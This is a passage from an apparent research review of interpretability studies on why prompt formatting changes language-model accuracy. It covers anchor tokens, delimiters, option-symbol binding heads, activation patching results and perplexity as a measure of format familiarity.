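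The evidence for the second step, in which the model reads from the label words, is mostly correlational. In the deep layers, the last token's attention to the label words predicted the model's output with an AUC-ROC of about 0.8. In about 80 percent of comparisons, versus 50 percent by chance, a label word got more attention when the model output that label than when it did not.

In a more direct compression experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the solved examples and gave the model only some of their stored hidden states. The table shows the average accuracy on the four tasks.

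| What remains of the solved examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| States of field markers and label words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| States of field markers and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, best of 20 random selections | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Only the text of field markers and label words | 38.8% | 40.8% |

In GPT-J, the anchor states do almost as well as the full examples and 15 points better than the same words without the examples' content, so the label words' states must contain useful information from the text before them. But the best random selection comes within about 3 points of the anchors, so this information is not stored only at the label words.

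When the model had the states of the label words but not those of field markers such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", it gave common words like "the" a higher probability than any label. This is the more important finding for prompt formatting because a format change replaces the field markers and usually keeps the label words.

Wang and colleagues also trained a multiplier for the last token's attention to each label word, separately for every head and layer. GPT2-XL's average accuracy rose from 51.9 to 68.6 percent, and its accuracy on film reviews rose from 61 to 90 percent. The training used four additional labeled examples per class, so some of the gain may come from correcting a general preference for certain labels. Still, the solved examples and the model's own parameters stayed the same, so the model can evidently lose a lot of accuracy by attending to the label words in the wrong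 proportions.

### Field markers and line breaks

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, extended the search to all tokens of the solved examples. They distinguished template tokens (field markers and line breaks), stopwords (punctuation and common words such as "the") and content words. After the model had processed the whole prompt as usual, they prevented the test question's tokens from attending to one or two of these types. The labels and the instruction always stayed visible.

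The table gives the results for the 33-billion-parameter Llama model with four solved examples, averaged over six classification datasets.

| Visible in the solved examples, besides the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 81.6% |
| Template tokens and stopwords | 80.1% |
| Template tokens only | 79.2% |
| Stopwords only | 72.3% |
| Content words and stopwords | 48.9% |
| Content words only | 47.9% |

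Masking the content words from the test question lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, although they make up most of the text. When Bai and colleagues instead deleted these words before the model processed the prompt, accuracy fell to 70.4 percent, 9.7 points lower than with masking. In both cases the test question can draw only on markers, stopwords and labels, so the difference must come from content that the model had already encoded in those tokens. The difference was 17.9 points for the 7B model and 5.5 points for the 13B model.

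The large drop in accuracy without template tokens is harder to interpret. According to the table, a model with access to only the stopwords scores 72.3 percent, and one with access to the content words as well scores 48.9 percent. Extra information is unlikely to lower accuracy by 23 points. The line break is a probable cause, because it counts as both a stopword and a template token, and the main experiments mask it whenever they mask either type alone.

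A second set of results in the same paper supports this. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with more questions on three of the datasets. With template tokens masked, Llama 7B averaged 69.3 percent, compared with 30.2 percent in the main results and 81.8 percent with everything visible. They write that the larger samples changed the numbers by less than 1 percent, which isn't true of this setting. They also report that accuracy is much higher if the line break stays visible. They don't explain how the two sets of results otherwise differ, but if the second set left the line break visible, the line break accounts for about three quarters of the loss, and the words "Article:" and "Answer:" for the rest. That would fit the finding that many models are sensitive to the delimiter between solved examples.

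A model's internal state at a colon can also affect its accuracy. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Bai and colleagues let the test question attend only to template tokens and labels, with and without the colons. Masking the colons lowered accuracy from 66.3 to 59.5 percent in Llama 7B and from 68.5 to 59.8 percent in the 13B model. The 33B model lost only 1.9 points, which could be chance because the test set had only 277 questions.

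Newer models may spread the information more widely. In Gemma 3 4B, tested on three of the datasets, accuracy was 85.6 percent with template tokens alone, 80.4 percent with stopwords alone and 18.0 percent with content words alone. With only the template tokens masked, it was still 81.4 percent. The model seems to store similar information at template tokens and stopwords, so a format change that disrupts only one of these types might have little effect on accuracy.

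### Summaries at commas and periods

The experiments so far show that some tokens hold useful content, but they don't identify that content. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) is more specific because it studies a single property, sentiment. It identifies a direction in hidden-state space along which positive and negative text differ, and tracks it through the prompt.

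One task used by Tigges and colleagues describes two people's tastes, for instance that John hates parties and Mark loves them, then mentions an invitation to a gala. The model, Pythia-2.8B, has to predict whether John feels excited or nervous. Tigges and colleagues patched in value vectors from a prompt with the opposite tastes and kept all attention weights fixed. Patching the phrases together with the commas after them reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 75 percent. Patching only the phrases reduced it by 38 percent and patching only the commas by 37 percent, so the commas mattered about as much as the words before them.

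The summaries stored at punctuation mattered more when the phrases were further from the final answer. In a version with periods instead of commas, the researchers inserted irrelevant text after each phrase. With no added text, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens and 1.15 with 22. The solved examples in a few-shot prompt are usually much further than that from the final answer. If the trend continues, their delimiters should matter more than the commas in these short stories, but nobody has tested this at such distances.

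The effect also appears in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy to 62 percent. Removing it only from the commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent, which accounts for nearly half of the loss. Replacing each comma's entire state with the average comma state gave almost the same result, 81 percent. One direction may not capture sentiment completely, according to *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, but replacing the entire state does not depend on a direction.

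*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) trained a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states across all layers. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation marks, prepositions and words such as "the", and worst from nouns and adjectives. This shows that the hidden states contain information about the preceding text, but not that the original model uses it.

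They also deleted all punctuation from the text of two benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU in four models, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong-4k, which scatters facts through long irrelevant passages. The larger loss on long texts fits the idea that punctuation stores context. But deleting a comma also removes a clue to sentence structure, which makes the text harder to understand regardless of what the comma's hidden state contains. Deleting common words such as "the" and "and" lowered MMLU accuracy more, by 3.0 to 6.5 points.

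### Differences between models

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) changed the hidden states of punctuation without changing the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with "true", "false" or "unknown". One layer at a time, they set the hidden states of either all periods and question marks or all other tokens to zero.

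Punctuation counts as necessary in a layer if accuracy collapses without it, and sufficient if accuracy stays high with punctuation alone. It was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and in one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but necessary in none of them.

The GPT-2 result is weaker than it sounds. In the example, the question mark is the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so erasing it in the last layers would destroy the answer whether or not punctuation has a special role. The periods are better evidence because they come earlier in the prompt, and GPT-2 depended on them in its first five layers. Gemma should also fail when its last token is erased in the final layer, so its prompts may have ended differently, which would make the three models hard to compare.

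In a second experiment, Chauhan and colleagues avoided zeros, which don't occur in a model's normal use, by replacing the state of the first period with that of a period from another prompt. They then asked about the other prompt's content. In DeepSeek, the answers matched the other prompt about 20 percent of the time for swaps in most layers, but about 60 percent for swaps in layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the whole first sentence stopped working at about the same depth, which suggests that the sentence's content has moved to the period by then.

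Other delimiters hold no information that the model uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied rhyming couplets, in which a model could choose the second rhyme at the line break, before it writes the second line. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, copying the line break's state from another couplet had no effect on the rhyme above noise. In the models with at least 4 billion parameters, copying the state of the first line's last word did change the rhyme. The test used only five pairs of couplets, but it shows that a delimiter in a suitable position does not automatically become an anchor.

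### Whether a new marker changes what an anchor stores

A new marker always has a different hidden state, but this alone does not support the second claim. One part of the state could identify the marker while another holds the gathered content, and a format change might affect only the first part. The study of reformatted program code compared whole hidden states, so it could not separate the two parts.

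*Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) compares accuracy and the geometry of the hidden states across four prompt formats that differ in spacing, delimiters, capitalization and layout. This comparison can show whether accuracy and geometry change together, but not whether a change in geometry causes an error or what information the model stores at an individual delimiter.

Bai and colleagues changed the field markers throughout the prompt. They either swapped the two markers, so that "Answer:" preceded the article and "Article:" preceded the label, or replaced them with random strings of letters. These strings were either the same in every solved example or different each time.

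| Model | Original markers | Exchanged | Same random strings | Different random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 63.7% | 49.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 64.2% |

All four models did worse when the strings varied between examples. Bai and colleagues suggest that markers accumulate less information when they don't repeat. An ordinary format change applies the same new marker to every example, so the column with constant strings is more relevant to such changes.

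These losses are consistent with damaged anchors, but the experiment measured only accuracy. A random string also removes the cue that an answer should follow. Llama 7B's accuracy of 15.5 percent is well below the roughly 30 percent expected from guessing among the labels, which suggests that many of its outputs were not labels.

Larger formatting changes also don't reliably cause larger losses in accuracy. Llama 33B lost 13 points on average when meaningless letters replaced the markers in its prompts, while in Sclar and colleagues' experiments, adding or dropping a space or a colon sometimes changed accuracy by more than 50 points. Those were extreme cases from other models and tasks. Even so, if damaged anchors cause such swings, the damage must depend on details of the marker mostly unrelated to how strange it looks.

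Existing methods could test the second claim directly. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the described event fixed, varies its sentiment, and subtracts the negative hidden state from the positive one. A researcher could compute this difference at the delimiter after a review, once with a comma and once with a semicolon. The subtraction largely removes the part of the hidden state that only identifies the delimiter. If the difference shrinks or changes direction with the semicolon, the model stores the sentiment differently at the semicolon than at the comma.

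### Swapping anchor states between two formats

Testing the third claim requires intervening on the anchors of two formats that differ in accuracy. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that copies anchor states between two formats of the same item. Tigges et al. and Chauhan et al. instead copied states between prompts with the same format but different content.

The closest experiment is in *Lost in Reordering* (2026), which rearranged the words of Hindi and Malayalam questions without changing their meaning. It selected questions that Gemma-2-9B-it answered correctly in the original order but incorrectly in the new one. It then copied hidden states from the original run into the reordered run, for one category of tokens and one layer at a time, and counted how often the correct answer returned. The same procedure would work for formats, with delimiters and field markers as the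 categories. It would have to include every question, not just the failures, because copying hidden states can also make the model miss questions it answered correctly in the poor format.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studies how general instructions at the start of a prompt change a model's computation, and it tests separately whether hidden states change and whether that change affects behavior. For each model, it patches the five layers that changed most and the five that changed least. A model passes if patching the most-changed layers shifts the share of output lines that look like code by at least 0.01 more than patching the least-changed layers. This is a low threshold with only ten queries per model, and patching whole layers does not show which tokens matter.

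*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a cleaner design for the missing experiment. It runs each question with two prompts that differ only in the system instruction, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for a direct answer. It then replaces the hidden state of the last prompt token in the direct-answer run with a hidden state from the step-by-step run. The model, the direct-answer prompt and the rule for choosing output tokens stay the same, so any change in the answer must come from the copied state.

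To test formatting, the two prompts would differ only in the delimiter between the solved examples. Llama-3.1-70B would be a suitable model because Su and colleagues measured its MMLU accuracy at 80 percent with "!" and 64 percent with ")". If each delimiter remains a single token, the positions in the two prompts match. The researcher would store the states of the "!" tokens at one layer, replace the states of the ")" tokens with them, and compute the share $R$ of the 16-point gap that this recovers.

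If the solved examples are fixed, the researcher needs to store only one set of delimiter states for the entire benchmark, because the test question comes after the examples.

$R$ should be measured at many layers, because the useful information is where it falls. It has to be 1 at the input, where copying the delimiters' vectors turns the second prompt into the first. It has to be 0 at the output, because no other token attends to the delimiters after the final layer, so replacing them has no effect. If the delimiters cause errors mainly when other tokens attend to them in deep layers, $R$ should stay high through the shallow layers. If ")" alters the states of the surrounding words in the first few layers, $R$ should fall early, because the patch leaves those altered states in place.

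A high $R$ in the middle layers could result from either the content stored at the delimiter or the delimiter's identity. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could repeat the patch with states of "!" tokens that follow meaningless filler text instead of solved examples. These states carry the identity of the good delimiter but none of the examples' content. Suppose that at layer 30 the original states raise accuracy from 64 to 76 percent and the filler states raise it only to 66 percent. The recovered shares are then 0.75 and 0.125, so most of the recovery depends on content gathered from the examples, as the anchor account predicts. If both patches reached 76 percent, the stored content would not explain the recovery, and the model would just work better with an exclamation mark in that position.

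## Attention heads that match answers to option symbols

Even if delimiters and field markers pass on everything the model needs, the model still has to turn its choice into a symbol. For the silicon item, it has to judge that oxide is the right option and then output the letter attached to it. With Roman numerals, the item looks like this:

```
Question: In which form does silicon most often occur in nature?
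i. Metallic element
ii. Sulfide
iii. Fluoride
iv. Oxide
Answer:
```

Changing the label for "Oxide" from "D" to "iv" doesn't change the facts about silicon, so a model that chose "Oxide" before should choose it again. But it now has to output "iv". If it links "Oxide" to "iii", or favors "i" whatever the question, it gives the wrong answer even though it picked the right option. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, use the term "symbol binding" for the ability to map an answer to its symbol.

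Suppose a model judges a share $J$ of four-option questions correctly and binds a share $B$ of its choices to the right symbol. If binding errors are independent of the judgment and fall evenly on the other three symbols, then

$$\text{accuracy} = J B + (1 - J)\,\frac{1 - B}{3}$$

With $J = 0.80$, accuracy is 78.5 percent if binding works 98 percent of the time, and 58 percent if it works 70 percent of the time. Accuracy drops by about 20 points even though the model judges every question the same way. If $B$ falls to 0.25, accuracy is 25 percent for any value of $J$, so a model that scores at chance may still be able to tell which option is right.

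### Choosing an option before choosing a letter

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for the two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used school science questions from ARC-Easy to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state. The probes predicted which of the four options the model would choose.

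The probes could identify the chosen option in the middle layers at the line breaks after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", they could identify it only in later layers.

In a normal list, the first option is always A, so such a probe could be detecting either a position or a letter. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, so that a list might run C, A, D, B, and tested the probes without retraining them. At the end of the list, the probes in the middle layers still identified the chosen option's position but failed to predict its letter. Close to the answer, the probes predicted the letter but not the position. The models thus seem to select a position in the list first and look up its letter later.

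Wong and colleagues also patched hidden states along the directions they found with their probes, to check that the models use this information. They report that the results support the same two steps.

The line breaks in this experiment act much like the anchor tokens of few-shot prompts. A separate probe at the line break after each option could predict whether the model would choose that option. Changing the delimiter between options could therefore disturb how the model judges each option, as well as how it matches options to their symbols.

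### Why a correct-answer feature is not enough

The probe results suggest that the model might store a correct-answer feature at the end of each option. This feature would be a direction in hidden-state space that represents how correct the option is. At the last token, the model would then only need to find the option with the highest value along this direction and output its symbol.

This can't be the only mechanism, because a hidden state depends only on the text up to its position. If a prompt lists the options before the question, the hidden state at "Oxide" can't depend on the question. The problem can also arise in the usual order, with the question first. If the task is to pick the largest number in the list and the first option is 40, whether 40 is right depends on later options.

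Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still gets 92 percent of ARC-Easy questions right when the question comes last, compared with 99 percent when it comes first. Changing the order barely changes which attention heads contribute most to the correct letter, both in this model and in two 3-billion-parameter Llama models.

The overlap in heads is weaker evidence than the argument from word order, because a head could use a correct-answer feature when there is one and other information when there isn't, and its contribution to the output would look the same. A correct-answer feature may well be part of the mechanism in ordinary prompts. But a format that weakens the feature doesn't necessarily cause an error, because the model can still compare the options at a later token.

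### How a model selects the symbol

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a task called Colors to study binding separately from knowledge. The prompt contains the fact that corn is yellow, a question about corn's color, and four colors labeled with symbols. All the models they tested could write out the color correctly every time, so errors in the multiple-choice version come from the format.

Models seem to learn binding at a particular point in training. The base version of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 7B went from near chance to almost perfect accuracy on Colors between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. Some of these checkpoints still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

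Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question in two prompts with the correct option in different places, such as A in one and B in the other. They then copied the last token's hidden state from one run to the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state before layer 24 did not change the predicted letter on the Colors task. Copying it at layer 24 or later made the model output the other prompt's letter. A single attention head was responsible for the effect at layer 24.

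The researchers also converted intermediate results into vocabulary scores (logits), as if the network had stopped at that point. The feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all four letters by similar amounts, while the attention heads favored the correct one. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any letter's logit.

When the correct option stayed in the same place but the symbols changed from letters to digits, the decisive layer was 29 instead of 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 carries the position of the chosen option and layer 29 carries the symbol at that position. Wong and colleagues found the same order in two other models.

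When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B initially gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the list. Olmo switched to the letters in the prompt at layer 29, and Qwen at layer 23. Neither model started with the wrong symbols when the labels were digits.

Earlier work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, described "correct letter heads", which attend from the last token to the correct letter and promote it based on its position in the list. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, these heads worked only partly with symbols other than A to D. Their patching used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so it shows where the model selects a symbol but not why some symbols lower its accuracy.

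### Accuracy with letters, digits and Roman numerals

Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, measured how much the choice of symbols affects accuracy. They tested five models on MMLU and on the two parts of RACE, a collection of reading comprehension questions for middle and high school students. Only the option symbols changed. They used probability ranking, so every answer was valid. These are the results for RACE-Middle, in percent:

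| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.9 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 49.5 | 23.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 65.2 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 64.7 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 83.8 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 78.5 | 65.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.4 | 54.5 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 25.9 |

Yang and colleagues report an average margin of about 10 points. The spreads for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark average 11.8 points, ranging from 1.6 for LLaMA3-8B on MMLU to 25.9 for Mistral-7B on RACE-Middle. Including a solved example in the prompt did not remove the effect. LLaMA2-7B's spread on MMLU was 13.6 points without an example and 14.1 with one.

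Most of this margin comes from Roman numerals, which gave the lowest accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations. Without them, the average spread falls from 11.8 to 3.6 points. The choice between letters, digits and x1 to x4 changed accuracy by more than 3 points only for LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B on RACE. The study is therefore much better evidence that Roman numerals lower accuracy than that changing symbols generally does.

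Mistral-7B answers 80 percent of the RACE-Middle questions correctly with letters but 54 percent with Roman numerals, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop. With Roman numerals, LLaMA2-7B scores between 25.5 and 27.2 percent on the three benchmarks, as would be expected if it picked nearly the same symbol every time. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may confuse "i" with the pronoun "I". Their prompts also end with an opening bracket after "Answer:", and "i" is a common token there because it begins "(i.e.", so the model might give "i" a high probability regardless of the options. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not break the answers down by symbol.

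### Which heads respond to a change of symbols

To find the heads responsible, Yang and colleagues used path patching. They ran a question with one set of symbols and stored the outputs of all heads. They then replaced the output of a single head with its output under another set of symbols, held the other heads at their stored values, and measured the logit of the correct answer. The causal effect of the head is

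$$e = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{original}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{other}}}$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. Suppose the logit is 10 with letters and 6 with Roman numerals, and patching one head lowers it from 10 to 9.8. The effect is then −0.2/4, or −0.05, meaning that this head alone reproduces 5 percent of the change. Yang and colleagues called a head a key component if its effect was at least as strong as −0.04.

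In LLaMA2-7B, only a small fraction of heads met this threshold, almost all between layers 15 and 25. LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. At the last token, the two strongest heads in LLaMA2-7B attended mainly to the four option symbols, apart from the start-of-text token and line breaks. One of them gave the most weight to the symbol the model then chose. Heads with weaker effects spread their attention over the text of the question and the options.

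This method may find heads that copy the option symbol rather than heads that cause errors. When the symbols change from letters to digits, the correct output changes from "D" to "4". If the method measures the logit of "D", any head that copies the symbol from the list to the output will have a large effect, even in a model that never makes a mistake with either set. The paper does not specify which token's logit it compares across the two prompts. The patching also uses random pairs of symbol sets rather than questions that the model got right with one set and wrong with the other. Changing the heads and measuring accuracy is therefore the more important test.

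### How much accuracy returns

Yang and colleagues did this in LLaMA2-7B with the 32 heads that had the strongest effects, about 3 percent of the model's 1,024 heads. They assumed that each head's output $v$ is the sum of a constant preference for certain symbols and a part that depends on the question. Averaging the output over 1,000 questions with all four sets of symbols should cancel the second part and leave the preference, $\bar{v}$. Their adjustment amplifies the rest:

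$$v' = v + \alpha\,\hat{e}\,(v - \bar{v})$$

The weight $\hat{e}$ depends on the head's causal effect, and $\alpha$ is 20. The weights average 1 under the paper's formula, so the part that depends on the question becomes 21 times as large for a head of average weight. This is a much stronger intervention than copying an activation from another run.

They also tried replacing the output of the same 32 heads with zero or with its average. The table shows LLaMA2-7B's accuracy in percent. The last column gives the recovered share for the adjustment, with letters as the good format and Roman numerals as the poor one.

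| Benchmark | A–D, unchanged | i–iv, unchanged | i–iv, heads at zero | i–iv, heads at average | i–iv, adjusted | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.5 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 27.9 | 35.9 | 0.94 |
| RACE-Middle | 46.9 | 26.0 | 35.8 | 32.2 | 39.3 | 0.63 |
| RACE-High | 39.4 | 27.2 | 31.6 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 0.44 |

On MMLU, the adjustment closed nearly the entire gap, so the model must still have most of the information it needs to choose the right option when Roman numerals label the options. On RACE-High, more than half of the gap remained. With the other symbols, accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +3.0 points. The accuracy spread across all four symbol sets fell from 13.6 to 3.7 points on MMLU, from 23.5 to 11.9 on RACE-Middle and from 14.0 to 10.2 on RACE-High.

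Setting the heads' outputs to zero is enough to produce about 70 to 80 percent of the improvement with Roman numerals. If these heads had been linking "iv" to the right option, removing them should have lowered accuracy. They more likely pushed the model toward a wrong symbol, while other heads matched symbols to options. Replacing the zeroed heads' outputs with their average instead gives a smaller gain, which fits this explanation because the average keeps any constant preference for a symbol.

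The causal effects matter more for choosing the heads than for setting the strength of the adjustment. When Yang and colleagues gave all 32 heads the same weight instead of weighting them by causal effect, 68 to 94 percent of the improvement with Roman numerals remained. They did not try adjusting 32 randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much the choice of heads matters. They also tested the adjustment in only one model, which was unusually weak with Roman numerals.

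### Labels copied from the solved examples

Two studies from 2026 report that changing a few heads or layers can reverse much larger failures, though neither study varied only the format. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) changed the labels of the solved examples in a task that asks whether a short description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the base model Pythia-1B got none of the dog descriptions right, compared with 56 percent when the labels were balanced.

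Liu ran each dog description with both sets of examples. He then copied the attention outputs at the last token from the balanced run into the all-cat run, in layers 7, 10 and 11 of the model's 16 layers. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. The paper reports a recovery of 98.4 percent, but these averages give

$$\frac{0.431 - 0.048}{0.443 - 0.048} \approx 0.970$$

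The difference probably arose because Liu calculated the recovery for each observation and then averaged the results. He excluded 3 of 400 observations because the gap between their two runs was below 0.01, which makes sense only if he divided by each gap separately. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the unrounded values could give at most 97.2 percent.

Two invented items show how the methods differ. In the first, the gap is 0.20 and the patch restores 0.22, or 110 percent. In the second, the gap is 0.60 and the patch restores 0.54, or 90 percent. The average of the two percentages is 100, but the total restored is 0.76 out of 0.80, or 95 percent. The results differ because averaging the percentages weights both items equally, even though the first has a smaller gap. In Liu's data, the difference of 1.4 points is unimportant compared with the confidence interval of 84 to 112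 percent.

Liu compared this set of layers with all 560 possible sets of three, which recovered 18 percent on average, much less than the chosen layers. Copying four heads recovered 88 percent. But zeroing the heads that most strongly favored the repeated label did not restore the right answer, so those heads, at least on their own, are not necessary for the failure.

Liu converted the hidden states of a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, into vocabulary scores. In layers 9 to 11, the right answer, "dog", ranked above "cat" for nearly every item with either set of examples, but later layers appeared to replace it. This doesn't show that the model had understood the descriptions, because all of these items described dogs and a constant preference for "dog" in those layers would produce the same result.

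The experiment shows that solved examples strongly influence which tokens a model outputs. When Liu labeled the examples with a mix of five words such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave those words 42 to 67 percent of the probability and gave "dog", which was not one of the five, less than 0.2 percent. In a few-shot prompt with new option symbols, the examples should therefore help the model produce a valid symbol, though not necessarily the right one.

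### Heads that respond to a suggested answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, added a cue toward a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B," without changing the question or options. They studied cases where the model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested option with it. Some heads, which they call readers, attended from the last token mostly to the letter in the cue. Others, which they call writers, attended mostly to other tokens but strongly affected the answer.

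Resetting eight heads at the last token to their outputs from the run without the cue reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switched answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, pooled over four types of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent. In a test on two models, heads selected without one type of cue still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the switched answers for that type.

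The evidence that readers pass information to writers is weaker than their names suggest. Patching most readers individually recovered almost nothing. A reader's attention also partly follows the answer the model is about to give. Even in prompts without a cue, the readers in two model families attended most to a wrong letter in 22 to 47 percent of cases where the model chose that letter, but in only 4 percent of cases where it answered correctly. In Gemma-2-2b, patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when the writers were held fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, but only 3 when the writers were held fixed, so the writers also pass on information from other heads.

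The recovery figures from Gupta and colleagues and from Liu aren't directly comparable. Liu measures the share of lost probability that is recovered, while Gupta and colleagues count how many of the wrong answers become correct after patching. Their count leaves out any correct answers that the same patch might make wrong.

Both studies also copied activations at the last token from a run that favored the right answer. Copying the activations of heads that write "D" into the hidden state there also copies the "D", so patching these heads can restore the answer even if the error arose earlier in the network and they only passed it on. Patching random heads doesn't control for this, because most of them write no letter. The results show that patching a few heads is enough to change the answer, but not that those heads caused the failure.

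### From option symbols to separators and spaces

Changing the option symbols changes the tokens the model has to output, whereas a new separator, delimiter or field-name casing usually leaves them unchanged, apart from a possible space before the letter. The heads that select "D" in the colon format can also select it in the hyphen format, unless the change disturbs the information they receive.

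Symbol binding can't be involved in 34 of the 53 tasks that Sclar and colleagues tested, because in those tasks the model names a category instead of choosing from a list of options. In one of them, task 280, the answer is a word such as "gender", and removing two colons from the prompt format raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent, one of the largest swings in the study.

Symbol binding may still explain accuracy swings on benchmarks such as MMLU, where Su and colleagues found spreads of 16 to 29 points between delimiters in four open models. The Colors task could test this. If a poor delimiter lowers accuracy on Colors while the model still writes out the right color in the same format, the delimiter interferes with binding. If accuracy on Colors stays near 100 percent, the losses on MMLU probably come from how the model judges the options.

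Liu tested five prompt layouts, with colons, arrows or line breaks as delimiters, on three sizes of Pythia. When all examples were labeled "cat", accuracy on dog descriptions was 0 percent in every layout. The failure evidently doesn't depend on one template, but a bad delimiter couldn't lower accuracy any further, so the test can't show how delimiters affect ordinary prompts.

Of these studies, Gupta and colleagues' comparison of chat formatting comes closest to testing a pure format change. They placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before a question with a misleading cue. The turns had the same text in both conditions, but one used user and assistant chat roles and the other used plain question-and-answer pairs. The Llama-3.1-8B base model followed the cue on 46 percent of the items with chat roles and on none without them. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and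 it covers only 41 items, based on 11 questions. If the result holds up, formatting can determine whether a model follows a misleading cue, although the researchers did not separate the effect of the role markers from the other effects of chat formatting.

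## Whether unfamiliar formats explain the losses

Attention, anchor tokens and symbol binding describe how a model processes a prompt internally, but they don't explain why a line break between examples should work better than "&". The reason may be the training data. A model trained on millions of lists separated by line breaks and very few separated by "&" may handle the second kind poorly, whichever internal component fails.

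If unfamiliar formats explain the losses, accuracy should be higher for formats that were common in training, and training a model on a rare format should remove that format's disadvantage. We can check both predictions without looking inside the model.

### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Developers often don't publish their training data, and searching it for texts that resemble a prompt is expensive. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, therefore used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a prompt with tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ it is

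$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Gonen and colleagues hypothesized that prompts with lower perplexity work better because the model has seen more text like them. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/10.

They tested this on three sizes of OPT, a model family from Meta, and on Bloom, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. For each task they wrote a few prompts by hand, then used GPT-3 and machine translation to paraphrase them, which gave roughly 90 to 180 prompts per task. The prompts contained no solved examples. The table shows the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for five of the seven classification tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the correlations should be negative.

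| Task | OPT 1.3B | OPT 30B | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.56 | −0.81 | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.02 | −0.21 | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.29 | 0.18 | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Offensive tweets | −0.50 | −0.11 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

Across all seven tasks and four models, 23 of the 28 correlations between perplexity and accuracy are negative, as expected, and 16 of those are significant at the 5 percent level. But most of the correlations are weak. The median is −0.20, which means that perplexity accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. For news topics with OPT 175B, it accounts for 59 percent.

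A comparison between models also suggests that familiarity, as measured by perplexity, explains only a small part of the differences in accuracy between prompts. When Gonen and colleagues listed the ten prompts with the lowest perplexity for each classification task, OPT 175B and Bloom had 7.1 of them in common on average. Of the ten most accurate prompts, they had only 3.1 in common. Chance would give about 0.8.

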